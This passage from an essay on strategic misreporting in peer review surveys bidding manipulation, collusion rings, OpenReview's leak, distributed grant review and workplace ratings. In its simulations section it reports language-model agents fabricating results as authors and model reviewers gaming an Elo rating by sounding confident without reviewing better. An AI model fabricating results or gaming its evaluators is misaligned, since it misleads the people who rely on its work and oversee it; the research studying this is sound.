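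This explains the extreme difference in the fourth round. Nearly every player used a strategy that works against honest opponents, but the test without reference rankings calculated the results as if the manipulators had been playing against each other. Under those conditions, their rankings didn't reliably help them. Because the test detects only manipulation that succeeds, it found manipulation in just 1 percent of draws.

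Stelmakh and colleagues offer another explanation for the low rate in the fifth round. They think the random assignment in that round happened to leave most players little chance of improving their position. When artificial players used the same approaches under 1,000 different assignments, the test with reference rankings detected manipulation considerably more often.

A course or funding agency without reference rankings therefore learns very little from a negative result. A positive result is more informative if the two assumptions hold.

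### Manipulating who reviews which paper

A reviewer who wants to help an ally must first be assigned the ally's paper. Many computer science conferences let reviewers bid, or say which submissions they would like to review, and these bids strongly affect assignments. At the 2021 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), reviewers had bid positively on 77 percent of the papers they received, and the organisers estimated that about four fifths of those matches might not have happened without the bids.

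Conferences have discovered real collusion rings but have published few details, and they can rarely be certain which other reviewers were honest. Jecmen, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review*, therefore staged a mock conference to collect bids whose purpose was known. They enrolled 56 students from a graduate AI course at Carnegie Mellon and made up 28 paper titles to match the students' interests. Each student became the author of one paper. Most belonged to a group of two to four allies, while six worked alone, each with a specific paper to target.

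The students first bid according to their own interests, as if they were going to review the papers. They then bid again to try to be assigned their allies' papers. They could discuss their plans, and the researchers warned them that the organisers would be looking for suspicious bids. There were 35 responses in the honest phase and 31 in the manipulative one.

Jecmen and colleagues then ran a standard assignment algorithm on the bids, mixing each group of manipulators with randomly chosen honest bidders. They counted a manipulation as successful if the student received at least one target paper. Twenty of the 31 students used one of two simple approaches, and these succeeded every time. A few tried more elaborate plans, which had mixed results.

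The small size of the conference explains part of this success. If the organisers assigned a student three of the other 27 papers at random, a student with three allies would have about a 31 percent probability of receiving at least one of the allies' papers. But manipulation still usually succeeded when the researchers generated artificial bids from the students' approaches for a conference with 5,000 papers and as many reviewers, where chance plays almost no part.

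The researchers also tried three simple detection methods, which each ranked all 28 reviewers from most to least suspicious. The best method ranked manipulators about seventh on average, or around the 25th percentile, so an organiser who investigated reviewers in that order would also question several honest people. The other two methods did no better than chance. But in the larger conference, one of them, which looks for pairs of reviewers who bid on each other's papers, became very effective against most of the manipulation strategies, because honest reviewers rarely form such pairs by accident there. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* that more sophisticated, existing fraud-detection algorithms can't reliably identify collusion rings from bids and authorship alone either.

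The participants resembled real reviewers in one respect, since a third of the reviewers at a leading machine-learning conference in 2016 were doctoral students. But Jecmen and colleagues warn that behaviour in a mock conference may not represent behaviour in a real one. Participants did not risk their careers or have to write a dishonest review after receiving an ally's paper. The study shows that people who try to get an ally's paper can do so easily, but it does not measure how many reviewers would try.

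### Simulations of whole conferences

Even the mock conference had only 28 papers and ended before reviewing began. To study thousands of papers over several years, researchers have replaced people with software agents. In addition to the 90 games played by language models, Li and colleagues simulated 6,660 conferences with agents that calculate which choice will get them the most acceptances.

Li and colleagues also worked out why a ring gains so little in a large pool when the conference assigns reviewers at random. Suppose that an author has m allies in a pool of A reviewers, and that each paper gets R reviewers at random. The chance that at least one ally reviews her paper is then at most

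Rm/(A − 1).

For a member of a 20-person ring, who has 19 allies, the chance is 4 × 19/9,999, or about 0.8 percent, with four reviewers per paper and a pool of 10,000. A pool ten times larger would make the chance about ten times smaller.

Bidding removes this protection. If the conference grants each ally's request to review the paper with probability π, the chance that at least one ally gets it is at least

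1 − (1 − π)^m,

which doesn't depend on the size of the pool. Granting just 10 percent of requests gives the same author a chance of at least 1 − 0.9^19, or 86 percent. To keep it below 10 percent, the conference could grant no more than about one such request in 180.

Some submission rules also seemed to encourage sabotage in the simulations. When every author could submit the same number of papers, agents sabotaged rivals in 10 percent of their opportunities. When authors with better past scores could submit more, the rate rose to 61 percent, presumably because a bad score also limited how many papers a rival could submit later. Compared with a conference of honest reviewers, the total value of the accepted papers fell by 1.5 percent under the equal limit and by 13.5 percent under the score-based limit.

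Restricting who may review can cause a different problem by letting eligible reviewers gain an advantage through sabotage. In one version, only authors with previously accepted papers could review, so only they could commit sabotage. When sabotage occurred, agents who were eligible from the start averaged 0.316 acceptances per round, compared with 0.287 for the rest. Without sabotage, the two groups did almost equally well.

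*Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller simulation with six language-model reviewers. Another model judged the quality of their reviews, and each reviewer's rating rose or fell accordingly. When the reviewers could see their ratings, some tried to raise them by changing their tone or sounding more confident, without consistently writing better reviews.

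In Li and colleagues' simulations, collusion changed more of the list of accepted papers than sabotage did, but only sabotage made scores a noticeably worse measure of quality. Every 1 percent of reviews that were collusive changed 4.4 percent of the list, compared with 0.7 percent for the same share of sabotage.

Collusion can harm individual authors without much lowering the overall quality of the papers a conference accepts. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) simulated a conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers. A pact between two people raised each one's chance of acceptance from 25.0 to 28.2 percent. When 5 percent of reviewers colluded in the most damaging way tested, 70 papers by honest authors lost their places, but the average quality of accepted papers fell by only 0.002 standard deviations. The papers that gained and lost places were all close to the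 cutoff, so they were about equally good.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CABAL*, found a similar pattern by running the same simulated conference with honest and with collusive reviewers. The conference had 100 papers and 140 reviewers, and a language model played all the reviewers. Collusion raised the share of targeted papers that were assigned to at least one allied reviewer from under 30 percent to more than 70 percent. Allies scored these papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than honest reviewers of the same papers did. The average score across the conference rose only from 4.34 to 4.72, even when about half of the reviewers who had submitted papers colluded. The detection methods the researchers tried either missed most of the colluders or flagged a large share of all reviewers.

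These simulations can help an organiser compare rules, but they are not evidence about how people behave. Zhou and colleagues told each agent whether to be honest or collusive, and they caution that their results don't estimate how common collusion is. Xing and Brian modelled agents who always choose what benefits them most, and had to assume values for important quantities that nobody has measured, such as the penalty for getting caught. In the laboratory experiments, most people act much less selfishly than those agents, even when dishonesty carries no penalty.

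Language models are no more reliable as stand-ins. Li and colleagues told each agent the payoffs, the permitted scores and the chance of an audit, so dishonesty was always an explicit option. Under the same rules, Qwen agents acting as authors fabricated results in more than half of their papers, while DeepSeek agents did so in less than 1 percent.

The two types of simulation gave opposite results for the effect of sabotage. Under the equal submission limit, sabotage slightly reduced the value of accepted papers among the calculating agents, but among DeepSeek agents the value rose by about 8 percent. This may be because DeepSeek authors less often chose to submit nothing in the games with sabotage. Nobody knows whether real reviewers resemble either type of agent.

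## Field evidence from conferences, grants and telescope time

In real peer review, reviewers have careers at stake and nobody instructs them to cheat. To study them, researchers look for interests that can be identified from records, such as a citation to the reviewer's own work in the paper or the reviewer's own application for the same funding.

### Citations to the reviewer's own work

Citations count in hiring and promotion, so a reviewer benefits slightly when a paper that cites her is published. In *Cite-seeing and Reviewing*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) examined whether reviewers also give higher scores to papers that cite them. They used 1,314 papers and 1,717 reviewers from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the 2021 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC). Both conferences hid authors and reviewers from each other, but reviewers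 could still find their own names in a paper's reference list.

Simply comparing the average scores from cited and uncited reviewers would be misleading. A paper that cites none of its reviewers may be off-topic and therefore weaker. Cited reviewers may also know the subject better, be more senior, or have asked to review the paper, any of which could affect how generously they score.

To deal with quality, the researchers kept only papers that had at least one cited and one uncited reviewer, and compared the scores that the two gave to the same paper. Whatever the paper's quality is, it is the same for both, so it drops out when one score is subtracted from the other:

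difference in scores = a × (difference in expertise) + b × (difference in preference) + c × (difference in seniority) + citation effect

Expertise came mainly from the reviewers' own assessments, and preference from what they had said they wanted to review.

An uncited reviewer may also have a good reason to give a lower score, because she is the person most likely to notice if a paper overlooks relevant work of hers. EC therefore asked reviewers to report missing references. The researchers read all 110 such reports and found only three in which the missing work was the reviewer's own and the complaint justified a lower score. They removed those three papers.

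| Conference and method | Papers | Extra score from a cited reviewer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC, regression | 283 | 0.23 on a 5-point scale | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| ICML, regression | 1,031 | 0.16 on a 6-point scale | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| ICML, matched pairs of reviewers | 60 | 0.42 on a 6-point scale | 0.10 to 0.73 |

An effect of 0.23 is the average if 23 out of 100 cited reviewers added a full point and the others added nothing. A full point from one reviewer improved a paper's position in the ranking by 11 percent on average, so citing a reviewer typically helps only a little, though it could matter to a paper near the cutoff.

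The effect may well be unconscious. When a paper builds on a reviewer's own research, she is likely to find its question important and its approach sensible, so a higher score from her would be sincere. Stelmakh and colleagues do not accuse reviewers of misconduct, or authors, who may have cited them for good reasons. They also caution that cited reviewers may be more lenient for some reason that the conferences didn't record.

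An earlier study by Beverly and Allman (2013) compared references to current and former committee members at a 2010 conference on internet measurement. A long paper's acceptance had a correlation of 0.21 with its number of references to members of the 2010 committee, and 0.13 with its number of references to people who had served in 2009 but not in 2010, and so had no say. The difference is in the same direction, but with only 109 long papers it could easily be chance.

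All of this evidence concerns generosity. The citation study doesn't examine whether reviewers who favor papers that cite them also mark down papers that compete with their own, and the first behavior doesn't imply the second.

### Grant applicants as reviewers at the Volkswagen Foundation

Rivalry is more direct in distributed peer review, in which everyone who applies must review other applications to the same call. *Applicants as Reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a trial of this by the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, in a programme for the humanities and cultural studies. All 140 proposals went through both distributed review and the foundation's usual panel. The 323 applicants each reviewed four or five proposals, producing 1,387 reviews, about ten per proposal. The applicants recommended ten proposals and the panel eleven, with three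 in common, and the foundation funded all 18.

The foundation ranked the proposals by a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme scores before averaging. Suppose ten honest reviewers give a proposal 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 8 on a nine-point scale, for a plain mean of 6.8. If one of them gives a 1 instead of a 7, the plain mean falls to 6.2. If the rule drops the highest and lowest scores, the mean falls only from 6.75 to 6.63. A 5 would have lowered the trimmed mean by the same amount as the 1, because the rule would have dropped it too. But if two reviewers give a 1 instead of a 7, the rule drops only one of the 1s and the trimmed mean falls to 5.88. Trimming can also discard the score of an honest reviewer who sees a flaw that everyone else has missed.

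Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues (2025), in *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?*, write that gaming didn't appear to be widespread, which they attribute partly to trimming. The evaluators also interviewed 20 applicants, panel members and foundation staff. Slides by Stafford (2025), a member of the team, list "some evidence of gaming" among the interview findings and quote a successful applicant as saying that "the pettiness is embedded within the process".

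These impressions were not tested statistically in the trial. According to *Applicants as reviewers*, the quantitative analysis examined how stable the funding decisions were and how consistently reviewers scored. Neither result would show whether the scores applicants gave depended on their own proposals. For example, if every applicant had scored every rival one point lower, the ranking would have stayed the same and reviewers would have agreed just as closely.

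The disagreement with the panel isn't evidence of gaming either, because chance affects the result so much that two entirely honest groups would also choose different winners. When the evaluators resampled the applicants' reviews 500 times, on average only 5.49 of the ten winning proposals won again.

The trial did collect data that could support a better test. Stafford reports that reviewers had to predict the average score each proposal would receive. An applicant who privately admires a rival's proposal but gives it a 3 might still predict a 7. An honest dissenter could do the same, but there is no obvious reason for honest dissent to be more common among applicants whose own proposals are close to the cutoff. An evaluator could therefore check whether the gap between score and prediction is larger for those applicants. A saboteur could defeat this check by lowering her prediction as well.

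### Telescope time at ALMA

The largest body of evidence comes from ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile. Astronomers request more than seven times as much observing time as is available. Until 2019, panels of six to eight reviewers scored about 100 proposals each and then met to discuss the better ones. ALMA moved most proposals to distributed review in 2021 and has used it for all but the largest projects since 2022. In distributed review, each team names a reviewer, who ranks ten proposals. If she doesn't finish, ALMA automatically rejects her team's proposal.

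Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, compared panel review with distributed review using more than 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews. They examined whether proposals fared differently depending on the lead applicant's region, gender and experience, and on technical features such as the amount of time requested. Most of the patterns from panel review continued, and they found no evidence that distributed review had introduced new ones.

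At ALMA, applicants who had submitted proposals in every round ranked significantly worse once their competitors were the judges. Carpenter and Corvillón attribute the decline to anonymity, which took away whatever advantage a famous name had given, rather than to the kind of sabotage seen in the envelope experiment, where students were hardest on rivals who had produced more than they had. The decline began in 2019, when panels were still reviewing and ALMA had just stopped identifying the lead applicant to reviewers.

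Reviewers under distributed review disagreed about as much as panel members did before discussion. Panel members had given scores and applicants gave rankings, so the researchers converted the panel scores into simulated rankings of ten proposals. The typical spread of the ranks given to one proposal was 2.63 places under distributed review and 2.59 in the simulated panel rankings before discussion. Two reviewers put the same two proposals in the same order 56 to 57 percent of the time under either system, compared with 50 percent for random rankings. After panel discussion, the figure was 63 to 71 percent.

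Carpenter and Corvillón examined patterns across groups of applicants, the diversity of the winning topics, disagreement, and the quality of written comments, but did not test whether reviewers' rankings depended on the reviewers' own proposals. If reviewers sabotaged proposals that threatened their own, the harm would fall on applicants of every region and level of experience, so the group patterns could stay the same. The panels were not free of self-interest either, since some members had submitted proposals themselves.

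ALMA's rules make sabotage difficult. Reviewers don't know whose proposals they are reading, and each judges only ten of about 1,600, so sabotaging one gains a reviewer little. The most a reviewer can do is move a rival from first place to last, which changes the average of its ten ranks by 9/10, or 0.9 places. That is close to the average's standard error from ordinary disagreement, which is about 2.63/√10, or 0.83 places.

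ALMA divides its observing time among regions, and proposals compete mainly within their own. Europe and North America each get about a third. A French applicant therefore gains more when a German proposal fails than when a Japanese one does. A study could compare how reviewers rank proposals from their own region and from others, much like the comparison of same-rank and different-rank colleagues at the Chinese firm. The test would be weak, because the proposals are anonymous and reviewers cannot be certain which ones are their closest rivals.

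Low effort is easier to see than sabotage in these data. In 2025, a group of 228 reviewers rated other people's written comments without seeing the accompanying ranks, and judged 10 percent of the comments to be low quality. At that rate, an applicant who receives ten reviews has a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one low-quality review. Carpenter and Corvillón mention reviewers who repeat the same feedback for several proposals or only summarise them, and suggest that compulsory reviewing may be part of the cause.

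### Funders that try to remove the incentive

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, has tried to remove applicants' incentive to sabotage rivals when they review each other. For a 2025 trial with early-career fellowships, it told applicants that they would review people from a different pool than their own (UKRI, 2025). UKRI's *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies* (2026) sets out a fuller version for a new call. Reviewers from Pool A judge only applications in Pool B, and vice versa, so a reviewer's scores can't affect the ranking of her own application.

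Suppose the funder can pay for four projects and picks the best two from each pool. A reviewer from Pool A who gives everyone in Pool B a 1 may change which two of them win, but she doesn't improve her own chances. If the funder merged the pools into one list and paid for the top four, her low scores would push Pool B down and open places for Pool A, so the protection depends on ranking and funding the pools separately. But if three of the four best projects are in Pool A, separate funding means that one of them loses to a weaker project from Pool B. Benson Marshall and colleagues therefore think the method works best when proposals are similar.

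UKRI also tries to prevent exchanges of favours. Reviewers don't receive applications from their own institution, and the assignment algorithm avoids pairs of people who review each other. Because the two pools review each other's applications, any loop of reviewers must have an even number of people, so without pairs the shortest loop has four. But reviewers can see who the applicants are, and a friend could return the favour in another call.

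The other safeguard is that moderators read the reviews, and UKRI may reject the application of anyone who consistently gives low scores without justifying them. This could penalize a reviewer who gives eight applications a 1 with a line of text each, but it does little about one who reviews seven fairly and finds a few plausible extra weaknesses in the eighth.

The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* (2025) reports that decisions in the 2025 trial came 53 to 65 percent faster than in typical UKRI calls. A measure of reviewers' consistency, on which 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.4 with three reviewers per application to 0.7 with nine. Averaging more opinions would produce roughly that rise in any case, since the standard formula for averaging independent judgements predicts 0.67 for nine reviewers if three give 0.4. The summary gives no measure of gaming, and the trial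 was badly suited to providing one. The separate pools removed the reason to mark rivals down, so low levels of sabotage there would be weak evidence about what applicants do when that reason remains.

RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes* lists the US National Science Foundation among the funders that have experimented with distributed review. In a 2013 NSF pilot, applicants could improve their own proposal's score by reviewing in line with their fellow reviewers. An applicant who ranks a strong rival last will usually disagree with the others and miss the bonus. But the bonus also creates a new reason to misreport. Suppose a reviewer thinks an unconventional proposal is the best of the seven she has read, but expects everyone else to rank it in the middle. She gains by ranking it in the middle too. High agreement under such a rule therefore can't directly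 show whether reviewers were honest, because reviewers who guess the consensus can agree just as closely.

### Collusion rings and the OpenReview leak

There is clearer evidence of reviewers trading favours than of sabotage, because colluders have to communicate. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the practice in *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (2021). Members of a ring coordinate in ways that unconscious bias could hardly explain. They tell one another the titles of their submissions, although reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote which paper. They then hide their conflicts of interest, bid for one another's papers and give them high scores, and some press the other reviewers to agree.

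In November 2025, a flaw in OpenReview, the platform that many machine-learning conferences use, exposed the identities of authors, reviewers and the senior academics who supervise them, so many authors learned who their reviewers were. Wang and Luo (2026) write in *ECHO* that the leak affected more than 10,000 submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, about 45 percent of the total. There were then reports of attempted collusion, harassment, intimidation and bribery directed at reviewers.

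The incident suggests that anonymity had been preventing some misconduct, since the same authors presumably wanted good scores before the leak but didn't know whom to approach. It doesn't show how often reviewers misreported, because an attempted bribe shows only that an author was willing to corrupt a review, and the reviewer may have refused. A reviewer who is harassed rather than bribed may raise an honest 3 to a 6 out of fear, which is still a strategic misreport because the false score protects her.

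Anonymous reviewers may be identifiable even without a leak. Wang and Luo built a program that compares the vocabulary and writing habits in an anonymous review with those in papers and in authors' replies to their reviewers. They tested it on 298 signed reviews from the F1000 publishing platform, with the names removed. From a typical list of 414 candidates, the program picked out a paper by the reviewer 34.6 percent of the time, and 56.4 percent with a stronger language model. Random guessing would succeed about 0.5 percent of the time. An author who receives a harsh review could therefore look for the reviewer's own submission and retaliate against it, if he or a friend is reviewing it. F1000 covers different fields from the machine-learning conferences, so the success rate at those conferences could be higher or lower.

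These cases show that collusion happens and how it works. Estimating how common it is would require knowing how many collusion rings conferences have missed. The mock conference at Carnegie Mellon, where simple checks on bids worked poorly, suggests that they have missed many.

### What scientists report in surveys

Surveys of scientists provide another kind of evidence. Those that Stelmakh and colleagues cite cover self-interested requests for citations, which authors receive in writing. Resnik and colleagues (2008) surveyed researchers at a US institute for environmental health. Of 220 respondents, 22.7 percent said that a reviewer had asked them to add unnecessary references to the reviewer's own publications. Fong and Wilhite (2017) surveyed about 12,000 researchers from many fields, and 14.1 percent reported that a journal editor had pressured them to cite the editor's journal.

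More than 40 percent of authors in several disciplines also told Fong and Wilhite that they would add unneeded citations before submitting to a journal known for requesting them, and 15 percent would do so in a grant proposal. These are admissions by people trying to please reviewers, not by reviewers who gave scores they didn't believe in, which is more embarrassing to confess.

Figures like 22.7 percent can easily make misconduct sound more common than it is, because they count researchers and not reviews. Suppose each respondent had received 40 reviews over a career. If a share r of all reviews contained such a request, and the requests were spread at random, the share of respondents who had ever received one would be

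1 − (1 − r)⁴⁰.

If only about 0.6 percent of reviews were dishonest, 22.7 percent of these researchers would have received at least one dishonest review. If 5 percent were dishonest, 87 percent of the researchers would have received at least one.

Authors also misjudge what they have experienced. A reviewer who asks for citations to a certain person's work may be a stranger who admires it, but the author will probably assume that the reviewer is that person. Disappointment adds to this, because a rejected author has a strong motive to believe that the reviewer was a jealous rival. When ALMA asked applicants to rate the comments on their proposals, they rated comments more favourably when these came with a good rank.

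People can also suspect less misreporting than occurs. An author has no reason to suspect a reviewer who lowers a 7 to a 5 and gives respectable reasons. Authors don't complain about inflated scores, and the rivals who lose a place because of them never see those reviews. Survey respondents may also be unusually satisfied. In the Volkswagen trial, 30 of the 127 applicants who gave feedback (24 percent) had won funding, although the foundation had funded only 13 percent of proposals. Respondents' concerns still included gaming.

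These errors run in both directions and are of unknown size, so the surveys can't be used to determine a rate. The surveys are most informative about self-serving citation requests, which a large minority of researchers say they have encountered. In one extreme case, an editor of the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* asked authors to add an average of 35 citations per paper, 90 percent of them to the editor's own work, and authors usually complied.

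### The comparison that would settle more

The most useful field study would compare how reviewers with and without competing submissions rate the same papers. The citation study used this design to examine a different reviewer interest, and neither the Volkswagen nor the ALMA evaluation used it to examine rivalry. Boudreau (2026) reviews the published randomised experiments in working peer-review systems and writes that causal research on peer review has been limited in general.

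Recent rules are making it harder to compare reviewers who have a stake in the outcome with those who don't. Large machine-learning conferences, as Wang and Luo note, now routinely require people who submit papers to review others in the same round. Funders are increasingly doing the same. The UK government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, updated in June 2026, requires each applicant to review up to five other applications, and UKRI's 2026 call gives each team between six and ten. As a venue relies more on its applicants, it has fewer reviewers without a stake for comparison. Those who remain are likely to be unusual, such as senior people who no longer submit much, and may be stricter or more lenient for reasons unrelated to competition.

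A funder with two pools of applicants could solve this by assigning reviews at random, with half of each reviewer's applications coming from her own pool, where a low score might help her, and half from the other pool, where it couldn't. Each application would then receive scores from both competitors and non-competitors. Differences in expertise or seniority could not explain a consistent gap between their scores, although reviewers might still produce some of it unconsciously, as in the envelope experiment.

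Such a trial needn't be very large. Stafford's variance figures for the Volkswagen scores imply a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. With 1,387 reviews split evenly, and even allowing for each person writing several, a funder would have a good chance of detecting an average markdown of about 0.3 points on the nine-point scale. Participants in the Gothenburg tournament favoured themselves by far more than that, so even if most of them sincerely overrated their own work, deliberate shading of a similar kind would be easy to detect.

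The funder would have to tell applicants which reviews could affect their own chances, since an incentive that nobody notices can't change behaviour. It would also have to either accept some sabotage in the half of the reviews where the incentive remained, or secretly leave those scores out of the decision. Secretly leaving them out would deceive applicants about how the funder chooses winners, which few public funders would want to do.

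### Is sabotage rare, or only undetected?

The agreement figures from ALMA allow a rough estimate of how much sabotage could have gone unnoticed. Suppose that honest applicants agree on the order of two proposals 57 percent of the time, as panel members did before discussion. Let s be the share of reviewers who manipulate their rankings and q the share of pairs that each manipulator reverses. The expected rate of agreement is then

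0.5 + 0.07 × (1 − 2sq)².

A reviewer who inverts her whole ranking of the ten reverses all 45 pairs, so q = 1. If she only moves her favourite to last place, she reverses nine of the 45, so q = 0.2.

| Share of reviewers who manipulate | Agreement if they reverse everything | Agreement if they move the best proposal to last place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| 5% | 55.7% | 56.7% |
| 10% | 54.5% | 56.5% |
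| 25% | 51.8% | 55.7% |

The observed agreement rate under distributed review was about 56 to 57 percent. If even a tenth of applicants had reversed their rankings, agreement should have been visibly lower. This is the best field evidence that crude sabotage is uncommon, at least at a large venue with anonymous proposals, where it brings little benefit. In laboratory experiments, too, few people distorted their reports as much as the rules allowed.

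Selective sabotage would be much harder to detect. If a tenth of all reviewers had each buried one excellent proposal, agreement would have fallen by only half a percentage point, and the many other changes at ALMA between the two periods could easily produce or conceal a difference of that size. The calculation also assumes that honest applicants would agree with one another as often as panel members did, although the two groups differ in seniority and in how they reviewed.

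Strategic scoring is just as hard to detect in grant review. Svege (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and attributed only 3.1 percent of the variation in disagreement to stable tendencies of individual reviewers, while 55.2 percent remained unexplained. Reviewers who were hostile to everyone would show up as a stable tendency, so there can't be many of them. But a reviewer who was unfair only to one close rival would add to the unexplained part, where her low score would look like an honest difference of opinion. Similarly, in the Volkswagen trial, about 71 percent of the variation in scores reflected neither consistent differences between proposals nor consistent differences between reviewers.

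Sabotage can be rare even where there is ample room for it. Honest reviewers disagree a great deal even when they have nothing to gain, and a reviewer at a large venue who scores one rival unfairly low takes a small risk for almost no benefit. The case that sabotage is rare is therefore fairly strong for conferences and observatories with thousands of submissions. It is weaker for a specialised grant call with 20 applicants who know each other's work, where a low score can decide who gets the money and reviewers can tell whom they are harming. The large evaluations don't cover calls of that kind, and a single round of that size would produce too few reviews for any of these tests to detect much.

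## Workplace peer ratings and published ballots

Small groups whose members know each other's work are common in offices and on judging panels. Some of these groups record who gave each rating and what that person stood to gain, so researchers can test directly whether ratings follow the raters' interests.

### Competing for promotion at a Chinese firm

Huang and colleagues obtained ratings from 2010 to 2014 for 153 employees in seven departments of the Chinese professional service firm. Each year, employees scored their departmental colleagues and themselves on 30 aspects of performance, and the researchers averaged the 30 scores into one rating from 0 to 10. To be promoted, an employee had to meet the firm's fixed requirements and finish in the top half of the employees of her rank in her department. The 7,778 ratings include 432 self-ratings, so the average department had about a dozen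 people in any one year.

The researchers fitted this equation to the 7,346 ratings that employees gave each other:

R = β₀ + β₁ × Peer + β₂ × Qual + β₃ × (Peer × Qual) + fixed effects + error

R is the rating a colleague receives. Peer is 1 if she and the rater hold the same rank, which makes them competitors for promotion, and 0 otherwise. Qual is 1 if she has met the fixed requirements and 0 otherwise. The fixed effects adjust separately for each colleague, rank, department and year, so someone whom everybody always rates highly doesn't distort the comparison.

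The table sets the rating that an unqualified colleague gets from raters of other ranks at zero. Those raters rate a colleague 0.165 higher once she has qualified (β₂), while competitors rate her 0.328 lower (β₂ + β₃ = 0.165 − 0.493). But competitors rate an unqualified colleague 0.436 higher than other raters do (β₁). All three estimates are significant at the 1 percent level.

| Rater | Colleague not yet qualified | Colleague qualified | Change on qualifying |
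|---|---|---|---|
| Different rank | 0 | +0.165 | +0.165 |
| Same rank (competitor) | +0.436 | +0.108 | −0.328 |

Average scores alone would make the competitors look like the kinder raters. If a share p of colleagues has qualified, competitors' ratings exceed other people's by 0.436 − 0.493p on average. With half of them qualified, competitors rate 0.19 points higher, and they would look harsher only if more than 88 percent had qualified. A personnel department looking for people who mark down all their rivals would therefore find nothing. But promotion depends on rank order, so raising weaker colleagues' ratings can push a strong candidate out of the top half, just as marking her down can.

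Huang and colleagues call the pattern "discriminatory generosity" and suggest that the high ratings for weak rivals may disguise the low ones for strong rivals. The firm promised raters anonymity in its instructions but kept an archive of who had rated whom, so a cautious rater might have wanted to disguise the low ratings.

### Sympathy, friendship and lenient raters

Sympathy could also produce much of this pattern. Competitors rated qualified colleagues only 0.057 points below what other raters gave them (0.436 − 0.493), so nearly all of the difference comes from their generosity to unqualified ones. Raters may sympathize with a colleague of their own rank who is struggling to meet the requirements, and stop adding points once she has met them. Friendship is a less convincing explanation, because raters would presumably give friends of the same rank the same bonus before and after they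 qualified, which would raise β₁ but leave β₃ at zero.

The firm's promotion records also fit the sympathy explanation fairly well. Unqualified employees could still be promoted in practice, and a good rating helped them more than it helped anyone else. In the researchers' model of promotions, moving up ten percentile points in the department's ratings roughly doubled an unqualified employee's odds of promotion, but multiplied a qualified employee's odds by only about 1.5. A rater competing strategically for promotion would therefore hesitate to rate an unqualified colleague generously, though she might still do so if the colleague were so far behind that a few extra points posed no threat.

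Differences in how generous raters are in general could also make β₃ negative, because the equation adjusts for who receives a rating but not for who gives it. Suppose that junior staff rate everyone leniently, senior staff rate everyone strictly, and fewer juniors have met the requirements for their next promotion. Unqualified colleagues would then tend to have lenient peers and qualified ones strict peers, so β₃ would be negative even if every rater were sincere. A separate adjustment for each rater would test this.

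Huang and colleagues offer some further evidence by treating department heads as judges with no stake. The heads' ratings correlated at 0.827 with the average rating from other ranks, but at only 0.520 with the average from competitors. Manipulation would lower the second correlation, but so would having few competitors per employee, because an average of a few honest ratings is noisier than an average of many.

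Employees also overrated themselves. Their own ratings would have put them at the 57th percentile of their department on average, compared with the 51st in the actual results. Many probably believed their high self-ratings, as in the Gothenburg tournament.

Whatever the motive, competitors' ratings had little influence on the overall results. The average rating from other ranks had a correlation of 0.982 with the average from everyone. When the researchers simulated promotions without competitors' ratings, the mean chance of promotion changed by only 0.0003, though it would change little in any case, because one employee who moves up a ranking pushes another down. About 47 percent of employees had exactly the same chance in the simulation, but the standard deviation of the changes was nearly 7 percentage points, against an average chance of about 56 percent. A few employees' prospects therefore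 did depend on their competitors' ratings, though dropping any group of honest raters would also cause some of that movement.

The study gives good evidence that people rate colleagues differently when they compete with them. It is weaker evidence of sabotage than the envelope experiment, because it found so little marking down of competitors.

### Coaches who rank their own teams

Coaches in American college football had a more public version of the same conflict of interest. In the USA Today Coaches Poll, they ranked the top 25 teams, including their own and their rivals'. The poll helped determine which teams played in the Bowl Championship Series, a small set of lucrative games at the end of the season. Kotchen and Potoski (2014), in *Conflicts of interest distort public evaluations*, studied the ballots from 2005 to 2010, using computer rankings as a benchmark free of financial interests.

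Coaches favoured their own teams, and did so more when they stood to gain more money. They also ranked other teams higher when those teams' success would bring more money to their own university. Kotchen and Potoski found that, even after allowing for direct payments, coaches favoured their own team and teams from their own athletic conference (the league in which a team plays most of its games). Coaches also favoured teams they had beaten, which made their own victories look more impressive.

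Some of this favouritism may be sincere. Coaches spend their weekends coaching and see little of most other teams. Steve Spurrier, then at the University of South Carolina, said he believed most coaches didn't know much about them. A coach who has prepared for a conference rival all week may honestly rate it above a team he has never watched, whereas a computer ranking treats the two alike. But ignorance doesn't explain why favouritism rose with the payment, so that rise is better evidence of strategy than the favouritism itself.

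The coaches' final ballots of the regular season became public in 2005, but coaches still voted in their own interest. That year, Oregon's coach ranked his own team fourth and Notre Dame ninth when Notre Dame was about to take Oregon's place in the series. Arkansas's coach ranked Auburn, from his own conference, third and left out West Virginia, the champion of another conference. Coaches may have been even more partisan when their ballots were secret, but the study can't test this because it has no ballots from before the change.

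### National favouritism on judging panels

International sports judges face a similar conflict when they score athletes from their own country. In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, Zitzewitz (2006) found that these judges gave their compatriots higher scores than the other judges did. The difference varied with the stakes, how closely people were watching and how subjective the element was.

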